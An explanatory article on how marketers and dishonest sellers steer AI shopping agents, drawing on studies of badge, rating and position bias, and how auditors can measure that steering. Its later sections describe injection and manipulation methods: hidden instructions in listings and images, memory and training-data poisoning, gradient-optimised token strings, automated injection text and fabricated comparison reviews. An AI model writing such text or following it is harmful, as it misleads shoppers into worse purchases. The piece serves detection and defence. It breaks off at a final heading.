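# How marketers can steer AI shopping agents, and how to detect it

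## How a shopping agent chooses, and where sellers can reach it

A shopping agent is an AI system that searches for products, compares them, and recommends or buys one for a user. Legal 500's *Agentic AI Shopping* (2026), a briefing for brand owners and their lawyers, describes a typical case in which a consumer asks for a waterproof running shoe under £120, and the software finds candidates, compares them, selects a size and places the order. Because the software chooses which shoes to compare, the consumer may never see the others.

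So far, most people use agents to search for products but make the payments themselves. In an October 2026 survey by Morning Consult for Visa, 54% of American adults said they had used AI for at least one shopping task, up from 47% a year earlier, but only 23% trusted it to handle payments, according to Infobae's *Los asistentes de IA que pagan por el usuario* (2026). This makes the recommendation the step worth influencing, and sellers recognize this. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a Gartner survey in which 61% of senior marketing leaders had adapted their content to help machines interpret it, and 39% had tailored product information, prices or offers to decisions made by machines.

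Much of that work does shoppers no harm, and some of it helps them. The problem is steering, which means changing a recommendation through something other than how well the product fits the user's needs.

### The agents and protocols in use in late 2026

OpenAI offers shopping help inside ChatGPT in several forms. In an ordinary chat, ChatGPT shows a row of products whenever a question suggests that the user wants to buy something, according to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*. A slower mode called shopping research asks clarifying questions and spends a few minutes preparing a buyer's guide. At launch it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini that OpenAI had trained for shopping tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, according to OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025). Another form is "dots", always-on agents that have been able to pay through ChatGPT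 Wallet since 13 November 2026. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026) reports that the user must approve each purchase with a security check, such as a face or fingerprint scan, and that only Pro subscribers in the United States have the feature so far.

Amazon's agent, Alexa for Shopping, merges an older shopping assistant, Rufus, with the household assistant Alexa+. Amazon says the agent draws on a customer's purchases, browsing and conversations, and can also buy eligible products from other shops through Buy for Me. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's claim of more than 400 million users in a year. Google lets people shop in AI Mode, the conversational side of its search engine, and in its Gemini assistant. Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal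 Commerce Protocol features* (2026) announces a Universal Cart that works across retailers.

Meta launched Muse in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that helps people meet their goals. It can compare prices and order items, and it gets the user's approval before buying anything, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails*. Amazon has blocked Muse from its store. Walmart let Muse sell its Black Friday offers and also has its own agent, Sparky.

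Two open standards carry product data and orders between sellers and agents. The payments company Stripe built the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) with OpenAI and Meta. It covers checkout, the cart and the product feed, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. OpenAI first used it for Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT, but dropped that feature in March 2026 after few merchants joined (Quartz, 2026). Google and its partners developed the other standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) presents UCP as a common language for businesses, payment providers and the apps where people shop. UCP is compatible with a separate payments standard, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Checkout over UCP began to reach Canadian shoppers in AI Mode and Gemini on 4 November, according to MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom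 AI płacić za zakupy* (2026).

The feed is the part of these standards that matters most for judging a recommendation. It is a machine-readable file in which the seller describes its own goods, and shoppers do not normally see it. Google invites merchants to reach AI Mode and Gemini with the feeds they already upload to its Merchant Center.

### From request to recommendation

For example, a user asks a shopping agent for wireless headphones under $150 to wear with glasses on a daily train ride. (*OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, in The Next Web, used nearly the same request to illustrate what such agents are for.) Seven listings, A to G, reach the final comparison. A listing is a seller's offer of a product, including its title, description, images, price, ratings and badges. The headphones in listing C suit this user best because they cost $129, are light and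 have strong noise cancelling. But the agent recommends the pair in listing F, which costs $145, weighs more and lets in more noise.

A shopping agent works from more than the user's request. It also receives standing instructions, which the operator, the company that runs the agent, wrote before the conversation and which users can rarely read. It receives saved memory too, the notes an assistant keeps between conversations, such as "wears glasses". Amazon gives the example of a customer who types a dishwasher's error code into the shopping app and gets advice for the right make because she once discussed detergent for that machine with the Echo device in her home. Muse also keeps what people mention and uses it for unprompted suggestions, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout*.

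The model uses this material to write one or more search queries. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, influence these queries. If a brand's name appeared next to praise thousands of times in the training data, the model may search for that brand by name. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT selects products, it considers, among other things, responses the model generated before it looked at any new search results, so the model can start with a provisional answer.

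The agent then usually works through three stages in sequence, which is the common design for search that feeds a language model. Operators seldom publish the details of their systems. OpenAI's help page, for example, lists the inputs but not how the system processes them.

The *retriever* fetches candidates, perhaps a few hundred out of millions, from an index of feeds and web pages. Because it has to be fast, it compares the query with each listing only roughly, by the words they share or by the distance between two lists of numbers that represent their meanings. Text that resembles the query scores well whether or not it is true. A product that the retriever misses cannot be chosen later, however good it is.

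The *reranker* is a slower model that processes the query and each candidate listing together, scores the listing, and keeps the best few, in this case seven.

The *generator*, a large language model, then receives the seven listings, along with reviews, other web pages, the saved notes and the standing instructions, and writes the recommendation. The order of the listings alone can change which product it recommends.

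Real agents don't always follow these stages so neatly. One that browses a shop's website may rely on the shop for the first two stages, since it types into the store's search box and the store's own engine ranks the results, including paid placements. Many agents also repeat the stages several times. ChatGPT's shopping research opens product pages directly, shows the user options as it works, and adjusts its search when the user marks one "Not interested" or "More like this". The choice of merchant comes after the choice of product. ChatGPT ranks merchants by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether they are the maker or primary seller of the item, and OpenAI warns that the first price shown may not be the lowest.

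Listing C was among the final seven, so the retriever did not drop it. F may have won because of its place in the order, or because of something in its text or pictures, a page elsewhere on the web, a saved note, the model's training or the operator's instructions. The agent may also have simply made a mistake. In autumn 2026 Visa had 22 personal agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair dryer, with 15 attempts each, and only 57% of the attempts ended in a suitable purchase or an appropriate suggestion, Infobae reports. Many agents never asked obvious questions, such as whether the television was for gaming. Ordinary failures are so common that a poor pick is weak evidence that anyone interfered.

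### Who can write what the agent reads

*A Trembling House of Cards?* (Mo, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how sellers could influence an imaginary agent whose user wants cheap, comfortable T-shirts for the summer. In one scenario, a seller adds phrases like "Best Seller" and "Discounted" to a description and floods the shop with fake reviews. In another, the seller retouches the photographs and hides a message in the background of an image, where people will not notice it. These scenarios are hypothetical, but Mo and colleagues cite reported cases in which GPT-4 followed instructions hidden in images.

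They also divide an agent's long-term memory into an external store, which holds data the agent can look up, and the model's parameters, which are set during training. This matters for detection because different people can write to each, and only the external store is easy to inspect or clear. Influence can therefore enter in five places, which are the listing, the web, the operator, the external store and the parameters.

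| Entry point | Who can write there | How long the effect lasts | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing, including the product feed | The seller; reviewers, real or fake | Until the seller edits it or the marketplace removes it. Reaches every user whose search fetches it | The public page; usually not the feed or any hidden text |
| Wider web: reviews, rankings, forums, comparison pages | Anyone who can publish a page or post a comment | As long as the page stays up and search tools index it | The links the agent cites; seldom the pages it read and did not cite |
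| Memory | The user; the agent itself, from conversations; an outsider whose text the agent reads and saves | Until somebody deletes the note. Follows one user into later conversations | The saved notes, if the operator shows them and the user looks |
| Training data | Anyone whose text the developer collects; the developer | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Reaches everyone who uses it | Nothing directly; at most a pattern across many answers |
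| Operator: standing instructions, ranking rules | The operator | Until the operator changes them, possibly without notice | Published policies and ad labels; rarely the instructions |

The last column overstates what a user can check in practice. Even the listing, which looks like the easiest of the five to check, can be hard to verify. ChatGPT may rewrite a product's title and description in simpler words, and it generates labels such as "Budget-friendly" from the information it has, which may include third-party data. OpenAI says that these labels are not verified statements and that it does not verify reviews or ratings. A seller's false claim can therefore reach the shopper in the assistant's own neutral wording, with no sign of who first made it. OpenAI also says there is some delay before new prices and shipping terms appear. If descriptions lag in the same way, a shopper who checks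 the page today may see different text from what the agent used yesterday.

A seller can reach a shopping agent through the wider web without access to a rival's listing. Legal 500 expects competitors to publish comparison content that intercepts queries for a better-known brand. Here, a page titled "F or C?" would serve that purpose.

Memory poisoning means planting a false preference or fact in the notes an agent saves about a user. It affects only one user at a time, but it persists. A planted note that a user trusts brand F, for example, would still influence the agent when she next shops for speakers. Amazon's customers can ask Alexa for Shopping what it knows about them and correct the answer, but few will think to do so before they buy something.

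Training data is the slowest way for sellers to influence an agent, and it leaves the shopper least to inspect. Data poisoning means adding material to a model's training data to make the trained model behave as the poisoner wants, such as by favouring a brand. As for the operator, OpenAI publicly states that ChatGPT's product results are not ads and that no partnership influences them, but a user cannot check this by reading one answer.

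### Optimisation, injection and the instruction hierarchy

Most of what sellers do at these entry points is called generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means editing their own content so that AI systems show or recommend it more often. The Business Times' *Who picked this gift?* (2026) calls it "AI-engine optimisation" and describes retailers who arrange their catalogues so that an agent can easily read stock and prices. Operators encourage this. Google lets retailers add "conversational attributes" to their product descriptions, to match the way people phrase requests, and is rolling out a tool that compares a brand's "share of voice" on its AI services with that of similar brands. A seller with that tool can edit a description, check whether the brand's share has changed, and edit again. These edits may make the description clearer or more seductive, so GEO is not inherently honest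 or manipulative.

Prompt injection is text written to act as an instruction to the agent and placed in content the agent reads. It can work because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the seven listings as one run of text, and nothing in how the model is built guarantees that it will treat the listings only as material to judge. A sentence in listing F addressed to the agent rather than the shopper may therefore change the agent's choice.

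Developers try to prevent this with an instruction hierarchy, training that makes a model give the user's words more authority than text it retrieves. They show the model many conflicts between the two and reward it for following the user. At best, the model learns a strong tendency to do so. The training also covers only instructions. If F's listing claims forty hours of battery life and the headphones last eighteen, the text contains no command for the model to refuse.

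### When influence counts as steering

A counterfactual makes the definition of steering usable: would the recommendation change if someone removed the suspect element and the product stayed the same? Agents often answer the same request differently from one run to the next, so the question concerns frequencies:

$$\Delta = P(\text{F wins} \mid \text{element present}) - P(\text{F wins} \mid \text{element removed})$$

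Each $P$ is the probability that the agent picks F, with the headphones, the price and the other six listings held fixed. If the agent picks F in 60% of runs with a certain sentence in its description and 20% without it, the sentence raises the probability by 40 percentage points.

A large $\Delta$ alone does not show steering. Deleting F's battery life from the listing may well make the agent drop F, simply because the agent then has less information about the headphones. To count as steering, the element must also have changed the choice by some route other than giving the agent true information relevant to the user's needs.

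Useful product information passes this test easily, even when the seller wrote it for a machine. "Weighs 210 grams" may strongly affect the choice, and it should when the shopper wears glasses under the headband for an hour a day.

Persuasive copy such as "the commuter's favourite", by contrast, offers nothing that anyone could check. If it raises F's share of wins, it counts as steering under the definition, even though it is ordinary advertising and mild cases hardly deserve such a negative label.

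To test the effect of a false claim, the tester should replace it with the true figure rather than delete it, for example by changing forty hours to eighteen, and see whether the agent still chooses F. The agent may have reasoned flawlessly from what it read, so its behaviour will look normal, and the evidence will be the mismatch between the listing and the product. Legal 500 notes that a claim does not become legally permissible because its target is an algorithm.

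An instruction aimed at the agent is the simplest case to classify once someone has found it. It carries no information about headphones, so any effect it has is steering. If the agent ignored the instruction, $\Delta$ is near zero and the seller only tried to steer the agent, which is still worth knowing about the seller.

Some cases remain unclear, including a few common ones. Suppose product F has both a false badge and planted reviews, and either alone would have led the agent to choose it. Removing just one doesn't change the choice, so a test that removes one element at a time shows no effect from either. Removing both together would reveal the effect, but the tester must first suspect both.

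A true "Best Seller" badge is harder to assess. High sales are some evidence that buyers like a product, but rather poor evidence that it sits well over glasses. How much weight a good agent should give the badge is a matter of judgement that more test runs can't settle.

Descriptions in the shopper's own words cause the most trouble. Suppose F's seller truthfully writes "comfortable with glasses", while C's seller didn't think to mention it, although C is even more comfortable. The agent learns this fact only about F, so the user gets the worse headphones, even though F's seller hasn't steered the agent by the definition. If both listings instead contain the same facts, and the agent picks F only because its wording is closer to the likely query, that does count as steering. Conversational attributes could easily produce this kind of steering.

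The definition also depends on "the user's needs", which the user may not have stated. If it isn't known whether this commuter cares more about silence or battery life, there may be no single best fit to compare a recommendation against. A tester can still report the size of $\Delta$ and describe the element that produced it, without calling the effect "steering".

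## Know the agent's ordinary biases first

The agent that recommended the headphones in listing F may have picked them because they came first on the page, carried a badge, or had a rating a tenth of a star above C's. Such features can influence an agent without any hidden text or planted note. To judge whether someone steered the choice, an investigator needs to know how much these features affect an agent's choices without tampering. Sellers want the same figures because a known bias is easy to exploit.

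### A mock shop with eight products

The most detailed measurements come from a simulated shop called ACES (Agentic e-Commerce Simulator), which Allouah, Besbes and colleagues describe in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). Its results page shows eight products in two rows of four, copied from real Amazon listings. A program gives a screenshot of the page to a model that can read images. The researchers ask the model for a good product of a certain kind for a typical person with no particular requirements, and it puts one item in the cart. The model can't open individual product pages, so during the test it learns about the products only from the screenshot.

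The researchers covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and generated 500 versions of the page for each. In every version they shuffled the eight positions, put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four listings, an "Overall Pick" badge on one of the others, and a low-stock warning on another. They also multiplied each price by a random factor, usually between about 0.75 and 1.35, and rescaled the number of reviews. They moved each rating up or down by as much as 80% of its distance from five stars, so a 4.5-star product could get anything from 4.1 to 4.9. Because the badge was assigned at random, products with it were no better on average than products without it, and any difference in how often the agent bought them was due to the badge.

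Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made close to 4,000 choices. To separate the influences, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for choices among several options. It gives product $j$ on page $i$ a score:

$$U_{ij} = \theta_j + \beta_{\text{pos}}^{\top} x_{ij} + \sum_{\text{tag}} \beta_{\text{tag}}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{tag}_{ij}\} + \beta_{\text{price}} \ln(\text{price}_{ij}) + \beta_{\text{rating}}\,\text{rating}_{ij} + \beta_{\text{rev}} \ln(\text{reviews}_{ij}) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

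Here $\theta_j$ is the product's own appeal, which includes its brand and picture, $x_{ij}$ records its row and column, and $\mathbf{1}\{\text{tag}_{ij}\}$ equals 1 if the listing carries that tag and 0 if it doesn't. The last term, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, is random noise. If $V_{ij}$ is the score without the noise, the probability that the agent chooses product $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{V_{ik}}}$$

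Each $\beta$ is a number estimated from the data, and adding a feature with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the product's odds of being chosen by $e^{\beta}$. A product with probability $p$ therefore moves to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\beta}}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4 the coefficient of the "Overall Pick" badge is 1.060, and $e^{1.060}$ is about 2.886. A product that the agent chose 10% of the time without the badge would rise to

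$$p' = \frac{0.10 \times 2.886}{0.90 + 0.10 \times 2.886} \approx 0.243$$

or about 24%. The same badge would take a product from 50% to 74%, and one that starts at 1% to just under 3%. This matters for the $\Delta$ in the definition of steering, because the same influence produces a gain of 24 points for one product and 2 for another. A small $\Delta$ measured on an unpopular product is weak evidence that the influence itself is weak.

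### What badges, ratings and places are worth

Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain text list of product data instead of the web page. The list is closer to what agents receive when they shop through product feeds. The table shows where a product that starts at 10% ends up after each change.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
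| "Overall Pick" badge, web page | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge, text list | 58.4% | 55.6% | 72.7% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher, web page | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher, text list | 22.7% | 25.7% | 16.4% |
| "Sponsored" tag, web page | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Sponsored" tag, text list | 5.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% |

The badge has a much stronger effect in the text list. An agent isn't necessarily wrong to give it some weight, as with a true "Best Seller" badge, but in the experiment the badge had no basis, and the agent had no way to find that out. Whoever controls the badge, normally the shop, can therefore strongly influence the agent's choice.

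A product with a "Sponsored" tag is less likely to be chosen than the same product in the same position without the tag. But sellers buy advertising to get a better position, which can easily raise the product's chances by more than the tag lowers them.

The effect of position depends on the model. If all eight products were identical, an agent with no position effect would pick each place 12.5% of the time. The fitted coefficients imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the top left corner 37% of the time and the bottom right corner 4%. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the second place in the top row 27% of the time, but the top left corner only 11%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most even, with a range from 6% to 20%. The position effect doesn't come from the way the models read screenshots, because it also appeared in the text list. There, first place multiplied a product's odds by about 7.5 with Claude Sonnet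 4 and by 2.9 with GPT-4.1, compared with last place, while Gemini's best place was third.

Agents that ask sellers for offers can have a similar bias toward the first offer they receive. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a study, Magentic Marketplace, in which agents tended to take the first proposal, giving fast replies an advantage of 10 to 30 times over good ones.

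The model can also express these effects as price changes. A seller who gains a feature with coefficient $\beta$ can multiply the price by $\lambda = e^{-\beta/\beta_{\text{price}}}$ and remain equally attractive to the agent. On the web page, an extra 0.1 stars offsets a price increase of 35% with Claude Sonnet 4, 67% with GPT-4.1 and 28% with Gemini. "Overall Pick" offsets increases of 92%, 65% and 138%, respectively. The largest figures are rough because the experiment seldom changed prices by that much.

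These figures describe tendencies across thousands of choices, and on any one page the agent may miss the better product. In a separate test, Allouah and colleagues showed models eight listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o, an older model, picked a worse-rated listing 72% of the time, compared with 29% for Claude Sonnet 4, 15% for GPT-4.1 and 0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When one listing was 1% cheaper than the rest, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it 9% of the time. Some of the models' explanations described the better price or rating as a display error, and others didn't mention the difference.

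### What a seller can gain, and how long it lasts

To test what a seller could do with this knowledge, the researchers then picked one product in each category at random. They gave GPT-4.1 a screenshot of the shop, the product's features and the sales of all eight products, and asked it to improve the product's title without inventing features. After one rewrite, the product's share of purchases rose on average by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

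The effects varied widely around these averages. In three quarters of the combinations of category and buyer, the new title made no statistically significant difference, but in the rest the difference was often large. A desk pad whose new title put its size, material and waterproofing near the front gained almost 22 points with GPT-4.1, about 5 with Claude Sonnet 4, and 2 with Gemini, too little to distinguish from chance. Optimised wording that works on one agent may therefore have no effect on another.

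A gain can also disappear when the developer updates the model. During the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview was slightly biased against products in the top row, while the release clearly favored them. A different brand of office lamp became the best seller, and one Fitbit watch lost about 25 points of share, although the products and their listings were the same. An auditor who sees a recommendation change overnight should check for a new model version before suspecting a seller.

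Newer models have since overtaken all three of the main ACES models. The older models' exact coefficients are of little use for judging an agent in late 2026, and it would be a mistake to use 1.060 in the formula for a current model. The method still applies, as does the finding that position, badges and ratings can each outweigh a substantial difference in price.

### A fake deal and nine newer models

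A test from November 2026 used models closer to those people now shop with. Its author, who publishes the site No Hacks, described it in Search Engine Journal. Nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google chose six Christmas presents, including slippers, a scented candle and an air fryer. For each present, they were given ten invented listings in the format Shopify uses to send product data to AI agents. The listings were identical except for one feature each, such as a higher rating, more reviews, a lower price, an award or a full refund. One had a note, hidden from people, instructing AI systems to choose it.

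Another was an obviously fake deal, with a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price a fifth to a quarter of its competitors'. The fake candle, for example, cost $6 and had 39,000 reviews, while the others cost $24 to $40. The fake deal appeared in 3,240 of the models' 6,156 shopping trips, and they bought it on 37% of those 3,240.

The rate varied widely by model. Claude Opus never bought the fake in 360 trips. The top models from the other two companies, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol, bought it 16% and 22% of the time. The six cheaper models bought it between 39% (GPT-6 Luna) and 60% (Claude Haiku) of the time. The author doesn't know why Opus did so well, but guesses that something in its training makes it look for this kind of trick. Claude Sonnet, from the same company, bought the fake 57% of the time, so a shopper can't infer much from the developer's name.

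The order of the listings changed on every trip. The models bought the fake 65% of the time when it came first and 34% of the time when it was anywhere else. In the logit model, first place multiplied the odds of a purchase by about 3.5. Newer models therefore still show position effects as large as those in ACES, at least on average across these nine.

On 315 shopping trips a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and on 137 of them it bought the fake anyway. Claude Sonnet wrote that an air fryer's price was low enough to be a trap, then reasoned that nothing in the data suggested one and leaned towards buying it. Models probably had doubts on more than 315 trips, because some of them don't show their reasoning. All of them could ask the shopper a question before paying, but they did so on only ten of the 315 trips, always about slipper size.

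A doubt of this kind is useful to someone investigating a purchase because it shows that the agent detected the warning sign. The investigator can conclude very little from its absence. A shopper who sees only the final recommendation may miss a warning that the agent had already written down.

The fake differed from its rivals in price, rating and number of reviews, so the test can't show how much each contributed. The author concludes that the rating determines which listing the models buy, because on trips without the fake they bought the 4.9-star listing 78% of the time and the lower-priced one 16%. But price must have mattered too, because the models bought the fake 53% of the time when the request was for "the best value", compared with 40% for "the very best" and 19% when the shopper stated no preference.

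The listing with the hidden note won only 14 of 6,156 trips, always with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that hidden instructions no longer work, because the listing had nothing else to recommend it and faced a better-rated rival on every trip. The account gives no comparison with the same listing without the note, so we can't tell whether the note had no effect on the other eight models or a small effect that the rival's better rating outweighed.

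The test has other limits. One practitioner ran it over two days, and the figures are self-reported, though the author says the requests and answers are public for others to check. The shops and products were invented, so the models couldn't recognise a brand or look for complaints about a seller. The author tested the models directly and not through the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps, which may add checks of their own. The 37% is best read as a measure of what these models do with a false listing when they have nothing to check it against. It doesn't predict how often shoppers will end up with fake goods.

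### False ratings as a lever

Even so, ratings strongly influenced agents in both the November test and ACES. Harvard Business Review (2026) reports a similar result from a study that tested eight common promotional techniques on four AI models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models in much the same way as they influence human buyers.

A dishonest seller can benefit from inflating a product's rating only slightly. Based on the ACES coefficient for GPT-4.1, raising a rating from 4.6 to 4.8 would increase how often the agent chooses the product from 10% to 37%. Few people would find 4.8 suspicious. The seller could raise the rating with fake reviews, which are illegal in many countries, or send a false rating to an agent whose operator, like OpenAI, doesn't verify ratings.

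As with other false claims, the agent's behaviour will look normal when a rating is false, and the agent may cite that rating as its reason. The investigator has to compare the rating the agent used with the product's rating at other shops, and check whether the reviews behind it are real.

### Sales talk that helps and sales talk that hurts

Sellers have the most freedom with a product's description. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) tested whether the persuasion techniques marketers use on people also work on language models. They listed ten fictitious products in each of three categories (coffee machines, cameras and books), shuffled their order and asked the models to recommend any number of them. In one version, marketing experts added a sentence using the technique to one product's description. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the description to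 include the technique more subtly, and paraphrased all the other descriptions so that product wouldn't stand out.

Claims of popularity, which psychologists call social proof, helped with every model. When an expert added such a claim to a coffee machine's description, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended the machine 42 percentage points more often, averaged over the eight machines with a statistically significant change. The study's averages leave out products without a clear change, so they overstate the effect a seller could expect for a product picked at random.

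Two techniques that shops constantly use on people backfired. Describing a product as exclusive lowered its recommendation rate with all six models, by 16 to 46 points for coffee machines and cameras. Scarcity claims, such as "only a few left", usually lowered the rate too, but by less. Stories about the product, comparisons with a worse option and appeals to the buyer's identity had no consistent effect.

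Advertising a discount can sway a shopping agent more than cutting the price. Filandrianos and colleagues halved a product's price in one test, and in another kept the full price but advertised a discount, typically about 26%, in the description. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among coffee machines whose recommendation rate changed significantly, the real price cut raised the rate by about 1 point (three machines) and the advertised discount raised it by 37 points (five machines). The other models showed smaller gaps, and for LLaMA-405b the two gains were equal. A shopper can easily check an advertised discount by comparing the price with what the same product costs elsewhere.

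*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures the strength of these cues in money. The researchers showed models two pairs of headphones with the same specifications, rating and price, and added one sentence to the description of either the first or the second. They then raised the price of the pair with the sentence until the model chose it only half the time, and took the increase as the sentence's worth. With GPT-4o, a line calling the headphones a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers was worth about 13%. The gap between C at $129 and F at $145 is just over 12%, so that one line could make up for the price difference if C and F were otherwise equal.

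Their method also showed that a cue that wins every comparison between equal products may still be too weak to matter between unequal ones. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with the best-seller line almost every time, but it did the same for headphones with a neutral factual sentence. Only the price test separated the two cues, since the neutral sentence was worth about 2% in price.

| Cue in the description | Recommendation rate or rank in *Bias Beware* | Worth with GPT-4o, according to Buecheler and colleagues |
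|---|---|---|
| Claim of popularity | Better with every model | 0.7% for "a popular choice", 21.4% for over 100,000 customers |
| Expert or authority endorsement | Mixed | 19.8% |
| Claimed discount | Mostly better | Not tested |
| Scarcity | Mostly worse | 1.6% |
| Exclusivity | Worse with every model | Not tested |

The two studies differ most on endorsements, which may be partly because of relevance. In Buecheler and colleagues' test, "Recommended by audio experts" was worth about 2% on a coffee machine, while an endorsement from the right field was worth 22%. Models also differ. The version of Claude Sonnet they tested valued the audio experts' endorsement at only 1.6% on headphones, partly because it reacted sharply to any price increase. At equal prices, it chose the headphones labeled "Only a few left in stock" 19% of the time, while GPT-4o chose them 95% of the time.

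Scarcity claims are therefore unlikely to help sellers, and in ACES too the low-stock tag had either no clear effect or a negative one. The effect of discounts is less clear. In the November 2026 test, the listing with a crossed-out "was" price was bought once in 2,915 purchases, but it competed with a better-rated listing each time. Harvard Business Review describes the effects of such prices as inconsistent or negative, and *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) also reports mixed results for lines such as "Flash Sale ends soon". The safest conclusion is that popularity claims with large numbers deserve the most suspicion, and that testers have to measure the effect of everything else on the specific agent.

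These effects are somewhat weaker on real listings. When Filandrianos and colleagues repeated part of their test with laptops and pet toys from Amazon, fewer products were affected. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a popularity claim still helped three laptops, and the largest gain was from 12% to 32%. Real descriptions are longer, so an added sentence has less effect. They are also already full of sales talk, so an auditor's baseline in a real shop is never a neutral description.

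### What the user's instructions change

Telling an agent to ignore these biases does not reliably remove them. Allouah and colleagues told agents not to be influenced by a product's position. With Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row had multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 3.5, and it still multiplied them by 2.8 after the instruction. The multiplier fell from 2.9 to 2.7 for GPT-4.1 and from 1.9 to 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Filandrianos and colleagues told their models to concentrate on product features. The penalty for exclusivity shrank with some models, but popularity claims still worked, and a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasoned at length before answering was no more resistant.

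Stating an actual preference reduced these biases more. When Allouah and colleagues added to the prompt that the user was sensitive to price, the effect of an "Overall Pick" label on the web page fell to almost nothing with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and to a fraction of its size with Gemini. The top row's advantage also shrank, but some of it remained with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. In early trials for *Bias Beware*, a request for products under $200 made the models sort by price and largely ignore everything else.

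A specific request therefore protects the shopper against badges and vague praise, but not against false numbers. It may even make things worse if the false number is one the shopper asked about. In the November test, the fake deal did best when the shopper wanted good value, because a $6 candle with a perfect rating matched that request.

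## Check the listing for text and images aimed at the agent

Badges, ratings and sales talk influence agents through parts of a listing that people also read. A seller can also add material meant only for the agent. The model that rewrote product titles in ACES was told not to invent features, but most of the methods below have no such rule. They range from gibberish to fluent product copy, which works better and is much harder to detect.

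### From gibberish to good copy

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave Llama-2, a model whose weights anyone can download, a list of ten fictitious coffee machines and a request for an affordable one. They wanted it to recommend ColdBrew Master, which cost $199 and almost never appeared in its answers. Because they had the weights, they could calculate how each token (a word or piece of a word) in an added string $s$ changed the probability of the answer they wanted. They searched for the string that minimised

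$$-\ln P(\text{“1. ColdBrew Master”} \mid \text{request, ten listings, } s)$$

The search started from a row of asterisks. At each step it replaced one token with another that the model's gradients marked as promising. After 100 steps the coffee machine had gone from unmentioned to first place. The resulting string was a jumble of word fragments, stray punctuation and bits of formatting, because the objective did not reward text that makes sense.

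The string's effect also depended on the order of the listings. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the ten machines, the string improved ColdBrew Master's rank in only about 40% of runs and made no difference in most of the others. For an $89 machine that usually came second, a string made for one fixed order lowered its rank about as often as it raised it. The strings were more reliable when the researchers also shuffled the list while searching for them.

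A seller without access to the model's weights can write an instruction to the agent, such as a demand to put the seller's product first. In the simplest version, the seller adds the same block of text to every product without optimising it. The text reads as an order to a machine, so the seller has good reason to hide it from shoppers.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, automated the writing of such injections. They collected manufacturers' pages for eight brands in each of 50 product categories, and had a second language model write text to put at the top of one page. Their method, a tree of attacks, has this second model propose several texts, tests how each affects the ranking, drops the weak ones and generates variations on the rest. The goal is to improve the product's average place in the answer over many shuffled lists.

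The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports that these texts also worked on the commercial search assistant Perplexity, raising a product by about three ranks. The researchers gave Perplexity the addresses of the pages, so the test didn't show whether its own search would have found the pages.

The same kind of search can be restricted to ordinary product copy. In an early example, *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024) trained a small language model to rewrite descriptions so that they would raise the product's predicted score and read fluently. Human evaluators found the results realistic.

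A seller using a current language model needs no training, only a way to see the ranking after each edit. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) includes a log of this kind of trial and error against a recommender that reads web pages. The attacking model had added a false claim of a number-one ranking to links on a business's page. When it repeated the claim across the navigation links, the business dropped out of the recommendations. The attacking model guessed that the recommender had treated the repetition as spam. After the attacking model removed the extra claims, the business came first.

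The most effective texts of this type come from CORE, an attack by Jin and colleagues (2026). One version searches for token strings, while the other two add fluent text, either apparent step-by-step reasoning that ends with the product or first-person reviews that compare it with its rivals. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a review that CORE wrote for a car's valve hose. The supposed customer explains what he needed, describes how two named competing hoses disappointed him, and concludes that this one is superior. The review moved the hose from tenth place to first.

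### What each method gains

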